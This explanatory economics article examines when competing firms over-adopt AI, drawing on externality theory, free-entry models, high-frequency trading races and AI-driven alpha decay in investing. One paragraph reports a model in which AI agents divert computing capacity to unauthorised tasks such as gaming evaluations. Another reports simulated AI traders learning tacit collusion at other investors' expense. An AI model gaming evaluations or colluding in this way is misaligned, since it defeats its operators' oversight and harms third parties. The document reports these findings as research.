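# Private and Social Returns to AI Adoption: When Competing Firms Invest Too Much

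## What are private and social returns, and when is adoption excessive?

The private return to an investment is what the investing firm gains from it, net of its own costs. The social return adds the gains and losses to everyone else, including rivals, customers, workers and the wider public. Economists compare the two to judge whether a market invests too much or too little in an activity, and since 2025 several have applied the comparison to artificial intelligence. A firm that adopts AI keeps the savings or extra profit, while some of the cost can fall on others. When many competing firms are in that position, they may together adopt more AI than is best for them as a group, or for society.

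About a century ago, the British economist Pigou compared private and social "net product" in *The Economics of Welfare* and observed that industrialists generally care only about the private one. They invest where they earn the most, which is also where the money does the most good only if the two products coincide. The two differ when there is an *externality*, an effect of one party's choice on others that the chooser neither pays for nor is paid for. Pigou's examples include a harm, rabbits from a landowner's game preserve overrunning the neighbour's fields, and a benefit, a lamp at a private door that also lights the street. The *wedge* is the size of the gap, measured either as the difference between the private and social returns to one more unit of adoption or as the difference between the adoption levels that each return would justify.

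Suppose a firm that sells bookkeeping software to small businesses can buy an AI agent that finds likely customers and writes to them. The agent costs $20,000 a year and brings in $52,000, so the private return is $32,000. Five rivals already use such agents to contact the same businesses. The extra mail makes recipients a little less likely to answer any of it, and each rival loses $8,000. The social return is therefore $32,000 − $40,000 = −$8,000, and the wedge between the private and social returns is $40,000. The firm still buys the agent because its rivals bear that $40,000 loss.

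### The ten-adopter example

Those figures follow from the rule that when n firms use the agents, each earns 100 − 8n before the cost of 20. For now, we assume that the small businesses neither gain nor lose, and that the mail goes unanswered.

The first adopter earns 92 and keeps 72 after the adoption cost of 20. Each adopter keeps 64 when there are two and 56 when there are three, and this net gain falls by 8 with each additional adopter. Firms continue to adopt as long as they would at least break even. The tenth firm earns exactly 20, and an eleventh would earn only 12, so adoption stops at n = 10. At that point each adopter's net gain is zero, and so is the joint gain of all ten.

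When n firms adopt, their joint gain is n(80 − 8n). It peaks at n = 5, where each adopter gains 40 and the five together gain 200. Firms adopt past that point because each considers its own gain and ignores the 8 it takes from every existing adopter. The fifth firm gains 40 and takes 32 from the other four, so the group gains 8. The sixth gains 32 but takes 40 from the other five, so the group loses 8. The tenth gains nothing and takes 72 from the other nine.

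*The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (Gordon, 1954) describes the same problem in fishing. Nobody owns the sea, so boats keep arriving until the fishery yields no economic rent, meaning no earnings beyond the cost of fishing. Gordon argued that most of what people called depletion or overexploitation was a symptom of that missing rent. In the software example, the attention of small businesses corresponds to the fish.

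A Pigouvian tax charges for each unit of an activity an amount equal to the harm that unit causes others. This makes the private return equal to the social return, so firms acting in their own interest choose the socially best amount of the activity.

Here the right charge is 40 per adopter, the harm that a sixth firm would do to the first five. The sixth firm would earn only 32 before the charge, so it stays out. The fifth would earn 40 and just break even, so adoption settles at five. The five firms are no richer than the ten were, since they pay their entire gain of 200 to the government, but that revenue is a net gain that ten adopters didn't produce. A real government would first have to measure the harm, which is much harder than calculating it from a formula.

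If adoption helps other firms, the same reasoning calls for a subsidy. In *Investment Subsidies with Spillovers and Endogenous Private Information*, Colombo, Femminis and Pavan (2025) model firms deciding whether to adopt a new technology such as AI, where each adopter becomes more productive as more firms adopt. Each firm ignores the benefit its adoption brings to others, so the Pigouvian correction pays firms to invest.

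### When the lost earnings go to customers

We now change one assumption. Recipients answer as readily as before, but the adopters compete for them by cutting prices, so when a new adopter arrives, the existing adopters' customers save whatever those adopters lose. Each adopter still earns 100 − 8n and pays 20, so the two situations look the same to each firm.

The tenth firm still takes 72 from the other nine, but their customers now gain that 72, so the two amounts cancel. This leaves the newcomer's own net gain, which is zero for the tenth firm and positive for all the earlier ones. The newcomer earns less as n rises because it sells to customers who value the product less than earlier customers did, so its lower price is a fair measure of what it adds. The social return to each adoption therefore equals the private return, and firms that follow the private return stop at the right number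 of adopters.

| Adopters | Net gain of each | Joint gain of adopters | Customers' gain from lower prices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 72 | 0 | 72 |
| 5 | 40 | 200 | 80 | 280 |
| 8 | 16 | 128 | 224 | 352 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 360 | 360 |
| 11 | −8 | −88 | 440 | 352 |

Ten adopters is now an efficient number, though nine would be equally efficient because the tenth only breaks even. The charge of 40 created 200 of value when the mail went unanswered, but it would now hold adoption at five and destroy 80 of value.

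Economists call the unanswered mail a real or technological externality, because one firm's action directly reduces what another can produce or earn. The price cut is a *pecuniary externality*, which affects others only through prices and so is often a transfer rather than a loss. Pigou called it a "specious fallacy" to count the lost value of old plant as a cost of a new production method. If it were counted, he pointed out, railways should have compensated the canals, and towns would be right to delay electric light to protect their gasworks. His proof considers each unit of output separately. New machinery takes over a unit only when its total cost is below the running cost of the old machinery. The price then falls so far that the old machinery would have earned nothing on that unit, and the buyer saves exactly what the old owner loses.

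Pigou took seriously the objection that fear of rapid obsolescence might discourage firms from building plant. He thought holding back new methods would probably do more harm, because people are more likely to improve a method when they can watch it in use.

Falling earnings per adopter are therefore weak evidence of excessive adoption. They fit the crowded inbox and the price war equally well, and telling the two apart requires knowing where the lost money went. Some losses from AI clearly bring customers no matching gain. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a firm whose AI deployment exposes it to cyberattacks, with part of the damage falling on outsiders. A planner who counts the outsiders' losses faces, in effect, a more severe threat than the firm does. The planner never deploys more AI than the firm, and in some cases deploys none where the firm would deploy some.

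### When price effects cause real losses

Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986), in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, set out the conditions under which gains and losses from a price change cancel. When a price falls, buyers gain what sellers lose on the units they trade. People also change what they buy and produce, but if the price change is small, these adjustments have almost no effect on total welfare, because everyone was already making their best choice at prices that reflected true costs. If prices don't reflect true costs, for instance because of a monopoly or a distorting tax, the effect of these adjustments can no longer be assumed to be negligible.

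Greenwald and Stiglitz showed that imperfect information and missing markets also make market outcomes wasteful, and they thought this covered "for practical purposes, all economies." Their test is to introduce a small tax or subsidy, compensate every household so that it is as well off as before, and see whether the government has money left over. If it does, the original outcome was wasteful even given the existing markets and information. Nothing is left over when markets are complete, information is good and there are no direct harms, but when markets are missing or information is imperfect, some tax or subsidy almost always leaves a surplus.

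Insurance is the most familiar missing market. In *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete*, Lee and Zeckhauser (1982) modeled two groups, each producing a different good, who must choose a production method before they know which of two equally likely situations will arise. Because no one can buy insurance, people cannot trade income across the two situations in advance, and price changes then move income between people who value it differently. Everyone would be better off if all producers took more risk in the first numerical case and less in the second. The gain in the first case is tiny, with expected utility rising from 1.2091 to 1.2106.

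Borrowing limits matter in a similar way. Beraja and Zorzi, cited in *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026), showed that automation is inefficient when the workers it displaces cannot borrow freely while they look for new jobs. Workers who cannot borrow to spread the loss over later years have to cut spending at once, and the automating firm has no reason to consider that hardship.

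A third reason adoption can be excessive is its effect on AI agents' incentives. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Pinter (2026) models firms whose AI agents split computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as gaming an evaluation. If all firms install more capacity, they bid up wages. The higher wage itself only transfers income from owners to workers. But it also makes useful AI work less profitable, so the agents divert more capacity to the unauthorised task, and no one gains from the lost production. Each investor takes the wage as given and so ignores this effect when deciding how much to invest.

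These results are easy to overuse because nearly every market has gaps in information or insurance, so one can nearly always claim that a price effect might cause a real loss. That claim does not establish that the loss is large, or even that it points towards too much investment, as the two cases in Lee and Zeckhauser show. Anyone who argues that AI adoption is excessive because of its effect on prices has to identify the missing market or the distorted incentive.

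### Too much by which benchmark?

The literature on AI judges whether adoption is excessive against two main benchmarks. The *cooperative optimum* is the adoption level that maximises the firms' joint profit, ignoring effects on everyone else. The *social optimum* is the level a planner would choose when counting everyone's gains and losses.

In the crowded-inbox version of the example, the cooperative and social optimums are both five adopters, because no one outside the group gains or loses. In the price-cutting version, the cooperative optimum is still five, but the social optimum is ten. The firms would gain 200 by colluding to hold adoption at five, and their customers would lose 280. The social optimum can also be lower than the cooperative one. If each agent's mail wastes 16 worth of the small businesses' time, the total gain becomes 64n − 8n², which peaks at four adopters.

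Proof that firms overinvest relative to the cooperative optimum shows only that they are hurting one another, unless the effects on customers are also counted. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use two benchmarks in their model of firms that replace workers with AI: the sum of all owners' profits, and a planner's weighted sum, with weight μ on workers' income and 1 − μ on profits. They find that firms automate too much even by the first benchmark, so their result doesn't depend on special concern for workers. But neither benchmark includes buyers' gains when the sector's price falls, and lost demand does lower the price in their baseline model. The planner could therefore count a transfer to buyers as a loss.

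*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) studies companies that pay for computing power to make their AI models more capable. It measures social welfare as profits plus users' gains, minus the cost of computing. By that standard, a company invests too much only if the profit it takes from rivals, known as business stealing, is larger than the benefit to users that it doesn't capture as revenue. When users' gains are included, theory alone can't determine whether companies invest too much or too little.

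### Overinvestment and bad bets

Social overinvestment requires a gap between private and social returns, and it can occur even when every firm forecasts perfectly. No firm in the ten-adopter example makes an error, and the firms in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model automate too much even though they know exactly how layoffs will reduce spending. People also say "overinvestment" when they mean that a firm has wasted its own money, which is a separate problem. A firm that spends heavily on an AI system and earns little from it has misjudged its private return, and its owners bear the loss, along with its lenders if the loss is large enough.

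An investment can earn its owner a high return and still harm society. Pigou's starkest example is a loan that lets a foreign government fight a war it could not otherwise have fought. The financiers collect interest, while the public bears losses that may exceed it. The reverse also happens. Pigou noted that many improvements in industrial processes can be neither patented nor kept secret, so the extra reward passes quickly from the inventor to the public as lower prices. Suppose a firm spends 20 on working out how to use AI in claims handling, earns 15 before its rivals copy the method, and leaves customers 30 better off. Its owners lose 5, but society gains 25.

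Profits alone are thus a poor guide to whether society has invested too much or too little in AI. Widespread write-offs of AI projects would show that managers had been too optimistic about their own firms' returns. Whether society had invested too much would depend on what happened to everyone else's returns.

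## How can rivals' investments cancel each other out?

Decades before firms began adopting AI, economists worked out how competing investments can offset one another. A trader may pay for information that is useful only because others don't have it yet. A firm may pay to enter a market and then take most of its sales from the firms already there. The best measurements of this kind of competition come from high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell securities within fractions of a second.

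### The value of knowing first

*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) describes a community whose only good is corn. Each member has 100 units now and will have 200 next year if the harvest is good, or 80 if it is poor. Everyone puts the chance of a good harvest at 60%. People can trade claims that pay one unit next year only if the harvest is good, or only if it is poor. A good-harvest claim costs 0.3 units of today's corn. A poor-harvest claim costs more, 0.5 units, even though a poor harvest is less likely, because corn would be scarcer then.

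Suppose one trader secretly learns that the harvest will be good. The trader's 80 poor-harvest claims will pay nothing, but no one else knows that, so they still sell for 40 units of today's corn. That buys 133 more good-harvest claims, and the trader ends up with 333 units next year instead of 200. A bolder trader would put everything into good-harvest claims, announce the news, and sell some of them once the price had risen to 0.5.

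If everyone learns the news at the same moment, prices change at once, nobody wants poor-harvest claims, and each person has the same 200 units as before. Hirshleifer's answer to how much the whole community should pay for the forecast was "None at all!" The trader's extra 133 units came from the people who bought the worthless claims. Whatever the trader spent to get the news early is a loss to the community, no matter how much the trader gained.

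This result depends on a fixed harvest. Hirshleifer then let each person invest a little of today's corn to grow more in one kind of year. With this change, a public forecast has social value because everyone can invest for the year that is coming. A secret forecast doesn't change production, because someone who knows the harvest will be good still invests for a poor one. Corn for a poor year sells for more at the old prices, and they can sell it in advance to people who don't know the forecast. The forecast improves production only as it spreads, for instance when a trader who has already bought publicises it to push up the price. Hirshleifer concluded that when information can redirect production, people may or may not spend too much on it.

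He also separated foreknowledge, meaning early news of something that time will reveal anyway, from discovery, meaning knowledge nobody would gain without effort. The usual view, in line with Pigou's point about improvements that rivals can copy, was that inventors do too little research. Eli Whitney, for example, spent years trying and largely failing to enforce his patent on the cotton gin. But he was also the first to know how the gin might affect the price of cotton-bearing land, and could have bet on it. Profits from such bets have no fixed relation to how useful an invention is. They may make up for the reward inventors lose to copying, or be large enough to draw too much money into research.

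### When too many firms enter

Unlike traders who compete over a fixed harvest, a firm that enters a product market usually adds something, so we have to ask whether the addition covers the cost of entry. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, answered this for identical firms that sell the same product and each pay a set-up cost K. They assumed that as firms enter, total output rises and output per firm falls, and that the price is never below marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit). They measured business stealing by the fall in output per firm.

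Let q be each firm's output when N firms have entered, P the price, c(q) the cost of production and c′ the marginal cost. Each firm earns π = Pq − c(q) − K, and firms keep entering until π = 0. A planner who counts the gains of buyers and sellers alike looks instead at what one more firm adds to the total, W:

W′(N) = π + N × (P − c′) × dq/dN

The entrant considers only its own profit, π. The other term accounts for the N existing firms, each of which changes its output by dq/dN, which is negative. Each unit they stop making would have been worth P to a buyer and cost only c′ to make. The planner stops adding firms where W′(N) = 0. If the price is above marginal cost, π is still positive at that point, so another firm can profit by entering, and free entry leads to more firms than is optimal.

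In a simple example, the price is 100 minus total output, each unit costs 20 to make, and each firm pays a set-up cost of 100. Each firm chooses its most profitable output given what the others produce. With three firms, each makes 20 units and earns 300 after the set-up cost. A fourth firm would make 16 units and earn 156, so it enters. The other three then cut their output by 4 units each, so 12 of the new firm's 16 units replace theirs. Buyers value the 4 additional units at an average of 38 each, and each costs 20 to make, for a total gain of 72. The set-up cost is 100, so society loses 28 on an investment that earns the fourth firm 156. Firms continue to enter until there are seven and profit is zero.

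Mankiw and Whinston calculated that in markets of this kind, seven firms enter when three would be best, and 26 enter when eight would be best. The loss is 7.8% of the largest possible gain from the market in the first case but only 3.8% in the second. The second case has more surplus firms but a smaller loss because the low set-up costs that attract more firms also mean that each one wastes less. The loss disappears as set-up costs approach zero if competition also drives the price down to marginal cost. If firms collude to keep the price high, new firms enter until set-up costs have used up the collusive profit, and the loss remains.

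When firms take the market price as given and sell at marginal cost, P − c′ is zero and free entry produces the right number of firms, as in the earlier price-cutting example.

Product variety can reverse the result. Suppose the total benefit to buyers is G(f(q₁) + … + f(q_N)), where f flattens out as q rises, so that buyers prefer some of each product to a lot of one. The planner's formula then gains a third term, G′ × [f(q) − q × f′(q)]. This is what the newcomer's product is worth to buyers minus what they pay for it, a benefit the entrant does not capture. With one common choice of f, and firms that take G′ as given, this term always outweighs business stealing, so too few firms enter. Mankiw and Whinston found other choices of f for which too many firms enter.

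Theory therefore can't establish whether too many or too few firms enter markets with varied products, so economists have to measure it. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting* was one of the first attempts. It used data from 135 US metropolitan areas to estimate how listening and advertising revenue changed with the number of stations, and inferred the stations' costs by assuming free entry.

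### Why the race for speed doesn't end

In 2010 Spread Networks spent $300 million on a fibre-optic cable that cut the round trip for data between New York and Chicago from 16 milliseconds to 13. Budish (2023) recounted in *Viewpoint* that the cable was soon obsolete. Traders now measure their lead over one another in millionths or billionths of a second.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, traced this race to the rules of the exchanges, which accept orders at any instant and process them one at a time. Trading firms post quotes, offering to buy a security slightly below its value and to sell it slightly above. The gap between the two prices, called the spread, is what other investors pay to trade immediately. When public news changes the security's value, the old quote is briefly wrong. The firm that posted it rushes to cancel, while rivals rush to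 trade at the outdated price, which is called sniping. If the firm and nine equally fast rivals react at once, its cancellation arrives first only one time in ten, and a rival snipes the quote the other nine times.

Let L be the amount firms can gain in a year by sniping, or trading against outdated quotes, and let N be the number of fast firms. A firm that only snipes wins L/N on average. A firm that posts the quotes collects R from investors through the spread and loses L × (N − 1)/N to snipers. Firms can choose either role, so both must pay equally well, which requires R = L. The spread therefore widens until investors pay the full L. If speed costs each firm C a year, firms enter until L/N = C, so total spending on speed, N × C, also equals L.

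The total prize in a trading race, and the amount firms spend to win it, don't depend on how fast the firms are. A prize of $50 million a year supports ten firms that each spend $5 million a year. If all ten switch to equipment that is ten times faster and costs the same, each still wins one race in ten and investors still pay $50 million. But a firm that kept its old equipment would win nothing. This is a *Red Queen equilibrium*, in which every firm keeps investing to avoid falling behind, but none gets ahead. Prices of S&P 500 futures and of a fund that tracks the same index fit this account. The two prices briefly move apart whenever one market reacts first, and from 2005 to 2011 the profit from trading on the gap seemed to Budish to be a "constant" that competition did not reduce.

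### What the race costs investors

Budish, Cramton and Shim estimated that arbitrage between that one pair of securities was worth about $75 million a year, but it is hard to infer the market-wide total from one pair. Ordinary market data record only orders that change the exchange's list of quotes. Orders that arrive too late to win a race don't change the list, so the data omit them.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, identified races between traders using the messages that traders and the London Stock Exchange send each other, which include notices of failed attempts. The Financial Conduct Authority, a UK regulator, obtained about 2.2 billion messages about the shares of the 350 largest companies, covering 43 trading days in 2015. The researchers counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade against or cancel the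 same quote at almost the same time, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

There were on average 537 races a day in the shares of each of the 100 largest companies, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Each race was worth only about £2, but races made up 22% of trading volume, and six firms won 82% of them. Together, the prizes came to 42 pence for every £10,000 traded (0.42 basis points). Aquilina and colleagues calculated that ending the races would reduce investors' cost of trading by 17%.

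Their estimate for stock markets worldwide is about $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how close together two messages must be to count as a race. This extrapolates heavily from nine weeks of data from one exchange, though it also leaves out futures, currencies and government bonds.

The $5 billion is the size of the prize, and the amount wasted may be smaller. In the model, free entry leads firms to spend the whole prize on speed. In London, a handful of firms dominated, and they may have kept part of it as profit. Exchanges also take a share by selling fast connections, which Budish said bring US stock exchanges over $1 billion a year. These profits and fees only move money from investors to trading firms and exchanges. The cables, computers and engineers' time are used up, but we can't tell from the message data how much of the prize is spent on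 them.

### Taxes, bans and batch auctions

The sniping model assumes that speed has no social use, whereas *Equilibrium Fast Trading* (Biais, Foucault and Moinas, 2015) includes one. The same security often trades on many exchanges, and a fast connection helps an institution find a good price among them, so more worthwhile trades take place. But fast traders also see market information before slow ones do. Anyone who posts a quote sets a less favourable price in case the person accepting it knows more, and slow traders get that less favourable price too, even though they don't have the information.

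The harm spreads further in an earlier version, *Equilibrium High Frequency Trading*. Each new fast trader makes prices worse for everyone else, fast or slow. Some slow traders leave the market, and fast traders pass up trades that would have been worthwhile. An institution deciding whether to become fast ignores these losses, so investment ends up at or above the socially best level. For some parameter values, the model has two stable outcomes, one where nobody is fast and one where everybody is.

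A ban on fast trading would remove the harm, but it would also remove the benefit of better search. Biais and colleagues found that offering two kinds of market, one open to fast traders and one closed to them, would be better than a ban. Total welfare was highest with a single market for everyone and a Pigouvian tax on investment in speed. Unlike a ban, the tax lets an institution become fast if it gains more than others lose, but the regulator has to measure that loss.

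Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed changing the exchanges' rules instead. For example, an exchange could hold an auction every tenth of a second and fill all the orders in each batch at one price. A trader who is a tenth of a millisecond faster than its rivals would then benefit only from news that arrives during one particular tenth of a millisecond before each auction, which is one thousandth of the time. Even then, several fast traders who notice the same outdated quote would have to outbid each other, which would push the price to its new level. Batch auctions would therefore remove most of the profit from being faster, whereas a tax would only make speed more expensive.

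Exchanges could adopt such auctions on their own, but they have little reason to. In a model by Budish, Lee and Shim, the first exchange to switch would attract business and earn a profit. Its rivals could then copy it, and competition would eliminate both that profit and the exchanges' income from selling speed. All the exchanges may therefore keep the present system. Exchanges invest too little in better rules, while traders invest too much in speed. Budish thought a regulator might only need to get one exchange to switch first.

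### Did faster trading help investors?

*The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) reports that defenders of high-frequency trading say it has made markets more efficient and easier to trade in. Aquilina and colleagues accept that the move from human to electronic trading clearly lowered the cost of trading, but most of that decline seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before traders were competing over microseconds. The overall fall in spreads therefore doesn't show whether the later spending on speed was worthwhile. Replacing a trading floor with computers can be an excellent investment for society even if replacing a fast computer with a slightly faster one is a poor one.

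Hirshleifer's point about production is that better prices help society when they lead someone to build, plant or hire differently. Even if faster trading improves prices, no company will change its plans because its share price was correct ten millionths of a second sooner.

The evidence on the narrower question is good. Races were constant in London in 2015, and investors paid for them through wider spreads. The 17% saving is less certain because it was calculated, not observed on an exchange that had ended the races. No one in this debate measured the total effect of high-frequency trading, including its benefits.

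### When does the same reasoning apply to AI?

A simple test for overinvestment is to ask what has changed once every rival has the same system. Suppose brokers buy from whichever insurer first sends them an acceptable quote, and one insurer uses AI to reply in one minute instead of ten. It gains customers until its rivals install similar systems. Each insurer then has roughly its old market share but is also paying for AI, and customers get their quotes nine minutes sooner. If that time saving is worth less than the systems cost, the insurers have invested too much.

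Suppose instead that the AI cuts the cost of handling a claim from $50 to $30. Rivals may copy this system just as quickly and win back their customers, ending the first insurer's advantage. But every claim still costs $20 less to handle, so most of the benefit to society lasts.

Overinvestment of the first kind occurs only if much of the adopter's gain comes from being ahead of its rivals, and the gains that remain after they catch up don't cover the cost. The customers who switch must also have been profitable for the firms that lost them. If insurers were already selling at close to marginal cost, losing a policy to a rival would cost them almost nothing. An insurer can't avoid the problem by holding back alone, because it would lose customers to the rivals that invested.

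Many AI systems both help a firm gain at its rivals' expense and produce real savings, and the firm's profit from the system doesn't show how much comes from each. AI-driven investment strategies come closest to producing only gains at rivals' expense, because much of what one trader gains from an early forecast is another trader's loss.

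## Does AI trading use up the profits it is built to find?

Many investment funds use AI to look for *alpha*, the return on an investment beyond the normal reward for its risk. If investments with a given level of risk usually earn 7% a year and a fund earns 10% on them, its alpha is 3%. Funds earn alpha by finding securities whose prices are wrong. But buying an underpriced security raises its price, which leaves less for the next buyer to gain. Meng and Chen (2026) argue in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* that AI investment strategies are therefore "inherently self-defeating at scale." The fall in each user's return as more firms use the same method is called *crowding*, and their paper is the most direct application of this idea to AI.

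### How a signal wears out

Suppose a company's share price tends to drift upwards for several months after its suppliers report strong orders. A fund whose AI finds this pattern can buy early and profit from the drift. Other funds train similar models on the same prices, news and company filings, so they find the pattern too. When they all buy the shares, the price rises immediately and little of the drift remains. The funds then retrain their models on recent prices, which their own trades have changed, and the pattern looks weaker.

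Meng and Chen measure this process by a signal's half-life h, the time it takes to lose half of its excess return:

h = ln 2 / (θ + δ)

Here θ is the rate at which the mispricing would fade without AI, and δ is the extra rate that AI trading adds. They set θ at 0.012 a month, based on earlier research into how quickly stock-market patterns stop being profitable once academics publish them. Without AI, the half-life is 0.693/0.012, or about 58 months. A half-life of 18 months requires θ + δ to be 0.693/18 = 0.0385, so δ is about 0.0265. AI trading would then cause more than two thirds of the decay.

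Meng and Chen took the 18-month figure from estimates of how fast recent strategies have faded, then worked backwards from it to find δ. They present the figure as a result of their model when about 70% of institutions use AI, but it is an input, so the model gives no independent reason to attribute the whole change to AI.

With these numbers, a retrained model would estimate the signal at θ/(θ + δ), or 31%, of its original strength. Meng and Chen call this contamination of the training data, though the lower estimate correctly reflects how much profit is left. They then assume that heavy trading also makes new mispricings of the same kind smaller, while other events keep creating fresh ones. Above some level of adoption, trading has a stronger effect than those events. At twice that level, the signal's variance falls to a quarter of what it was. Funds move to the remaining signals, which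 then wear out sooner. They call this a "signal extinction cascade."

### Errors in the half-life model

Meng and Chen calculate δ as N × φ × ρ × a / λ. N is the number of institutions, φ is the share that use AI, ρ is the similarity of their signals, and a is how strongly they trade on a signal. The price impact, λ, is how far an order of a given size moves the price.

Dividing by λ contradicts Meng and Chen's pricing rule, in which an order moves the price by λ times its size. If each purchase moves the price further, the same purchases should correct a mispricing sooner, so δ should rise with λ. Under this rule a low λ is a sign of a deep market, but they describe it as a sign of a thin one, where small orders move prices a lot. They could defend the division if funds placed larger orders where price impact was low. An informed trader does this in Kyle's basic model from 1985, the source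 of the pricing rule, but the larger orders offset the lower price impact, so λ does not affect how much of the mispricing remains.

Multiplying by λ would not change their main conclusion. They assume that λ falls as adoption rises, but with their formula for λ, δ would still rise with every adopter. Each increase would be smaller than the last, whereas in their version each is larger.

Their use of ρ raises a more serious problem. Each AI fund in the model sees the true mispricing plus an error, and ρ determines how much of the error the funds share. If ρ is zero, the formula makes δ zero, as if AI trading corrected nothing. Yet the funds would all still be buying the same underpriced shares, and their separate errors would largely cancel out, so together they would correct the price very well. Shared errors push prices away from their proper level. Making funds' models more diverse could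 therefore reduce the danger of shared errors without making alpha last longer.

Meng and Chen also misdescribe the half-life curve. They call it falling and convex, but such a curve flattens out, so each new adopter shortens the half-life by less than the last, not by more as they claim. Suppose δ rises in proportion to adoption and reaches 0.0265 when 70% of institutions use AI. The first ten percentage points of adoption cut the half-life from 58 months to 44, but going from 60% to 70% cuts it only from 20 months to 18. On the same assumption, a market in which every institution used an identical model would still have a half-life of about nine months, whereas Meng and Chen say that alpha would disappear instantly.

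### Why funds might still adopt too much

A fund in the model weighs the extra alpha it could earn by using AI instead of human analysts against the cost of AI. Its managers also care about their careers. They are less likely to be blamed for a bad year if they did what everyone else did, so the pressure to adopt AI grows as their peers adopt it. Adoption continues until the next fund would gain nothing by adopting. Meng and Chen call this outcome a Red Queen equilibrium, like the one in the race for trading speed.

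Meng and Chen conclude that the AI funds' total gain after costs is also zero. This would follow if every fund paid the same for AI, as the ten adopters of sales agents did in the earlier example. But they assume that costs differ. Suppose ten funds each earn $10 million of alpha from AI, and their costs are $1 million, $2 million and so on up to $10 million. After costs, the tenth fund gains nothing, but the ten together gain $45 million.

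Their overinvestment result compares the share of institutions that adopt AI, φ*, with the socially best share:

φ* − φ(social) = career-concern term + fragility term

The career-concern term is the extra adoption by managers who want to stay close to their peers. The fragility term is the externality from a higher risk of market crashes, which Meng and Chen model more fully in a companion paper.

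Neither term includes the alpha that a new adopter takes from other funds, even though Meng and Chen give crowding as a reason for overinvestment. Leaving out this alpha is correct if the aim is to measure social loss. When funds compete away a mispricing, the investors on the other side of their trades get better prices and keep most of what the funds used to earn. Alpha decay is then largely a transfer, just as a price cut shifts money from sellers to customers.

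Society does lose the money, computing power and skilled work that funds spend competing for that transfer. Meng and Chen leave this loss out of their measures of welfare, which cover only the average accuracy of prices and the size of the worst errors. Their case for social overinvestment therefore depends on career pressure and crashes, and hardly at all on the decay of alpha.

The paper also gives two different locations for the social optimum. In the introduction, it lies below both the adoption level that makes prices most accurate and the lower level that makes markets most stable. In Proposition 3.11, it lies between the two. The second location is correct, because at any point below both levels, more adoption would improve both accuracy and stability. According to the same proposition, the market adopts more AI than the level that makes prices most accurate, but the paper's argument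 shows only that adoption exceeds the social optimum, which is lower.

### Why some alpha has to remain

Grossman and Stiglitz explained in 1980, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, why competition can't remove every mispricing. Research costs money, and if prices already reflected everything it could uncover, no one could recover that cost. People would then stop doing research, and prices would become less accurate. Markets therefore settle at what they called an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium," in which prices are wrong by just enough for traders to recover the cost of their research.

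This reasoning implies that if AI makes research cheaper, mispricings and alpha before costs will shrink, but some alpha must remain. Meng and Chen call the parallel with their own result exact, and it does hold for alpha after costs, at least for the marginal fund. But they also describe a market of similar AI systems in which alpha disappears even before costs. Funds in that market would have no reason to keep paying for AI, unless managers kept it to protect their careers.

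*The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) examines how AI adoption by other investors affects the value of upgrading to a stronger model. When other investors trade on an AI's analysis of public data, the price comes to reflect much of that analysis, so a fund can learn from the price what it would otherwise have paid to work out. In simulated markets where neural networks forecast and trade, wider adoption reduced the benefit of an upgrade by 44%. Meng and Chen expect funds to spend more and more on AI even though they gain nothing from it overall. Shimao's result suggests that this race can slow as adoption spreads, because the next upgrade is worth less.

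Shimao also identifies a social cost and a social benefit that alpha doesn't measure. Suppose one investor visits a supplier and discovers strong orders that nobody has reported, while another uses AI to find a pattern in public reports. Both can make money, but only the visitor adds new information to the market. As AI forecasts improve, investors rely less on private discoveries like the visitor's, so their trades reveal less of that information. In one version of the model, a measure of how clearly prices reveal private information fell from 2.47 to 2.26 when some investors first used advanced AI, and to 2.07 after everyone retrained.

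Investors with weaker tools benefit, however, because prices reflect analysis that they couldn't do themselves. In the neural-network markets, wider adoption made the price 12.4% more useful to a limited forecaster and 6.8% less useful to an advanced one. Shimao also gave two language models the same financial data and a made-up private estimate of a company's earnings. When the data included past share returns, the newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, changed its forecast about 6% less in response to the estimate than GPT-5.2 did. This small difference fits the idea that better analysis of public data reduces the influence of private information.

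Similar AI traders might even preserve their profits. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated traders that used the same algorithm and learned by trial and error. Without communicating, the traders learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than they would have under competition. In markets with little random trading, each was deterred from trading aggressively because a large price movement set off a period of aggressive trading that hurt them all. In noisier markets, they abandoned aggressive strategies after a few unlucky losses and never learned that these would have been profitable.

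Meng and Chen cite Dou and colleagues as evidence that similar AI systems reduce returns, but Dou and colleagues found the reverse. The AI traders kept their profits at the expense of other investors, and prices became less accurate. The experiments used simple algorithms in artificial markets, so they show that this outcome is possible but not how common it is.

### Have returns to AI investing fallen?

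Meng and Chen's own figures come from simulations, so they can't be used to answer this question. They created artificial portfolios to match the statistical properties of US regulatory filings and reported that the portfolios became 42% more alike between 2013 and 2024. In their simulated returns, the typical quantitative fund's alpha fell from 3.6% a year to 1.0%. They set the simulation to reproduce the drop in half-life from about 60 months to 18, so its agreement with the model is expected. Meng and Chen acknowledge that simulations don't establish that AI caused the decline.

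Research on actual funds gives the idea some support. Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026), in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, identified US hedge funds that said they used AI to make predictions and trading signals. According to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), these funds beat other hedge funds by about half a percentage point a month before 2017. After that, no advantage was detectable, even among the early adopters. AI funds did outperform other funds run by the same adviser by about 0.35 percentage points a month, which suggests that the strategies themselves had produced the extra return.

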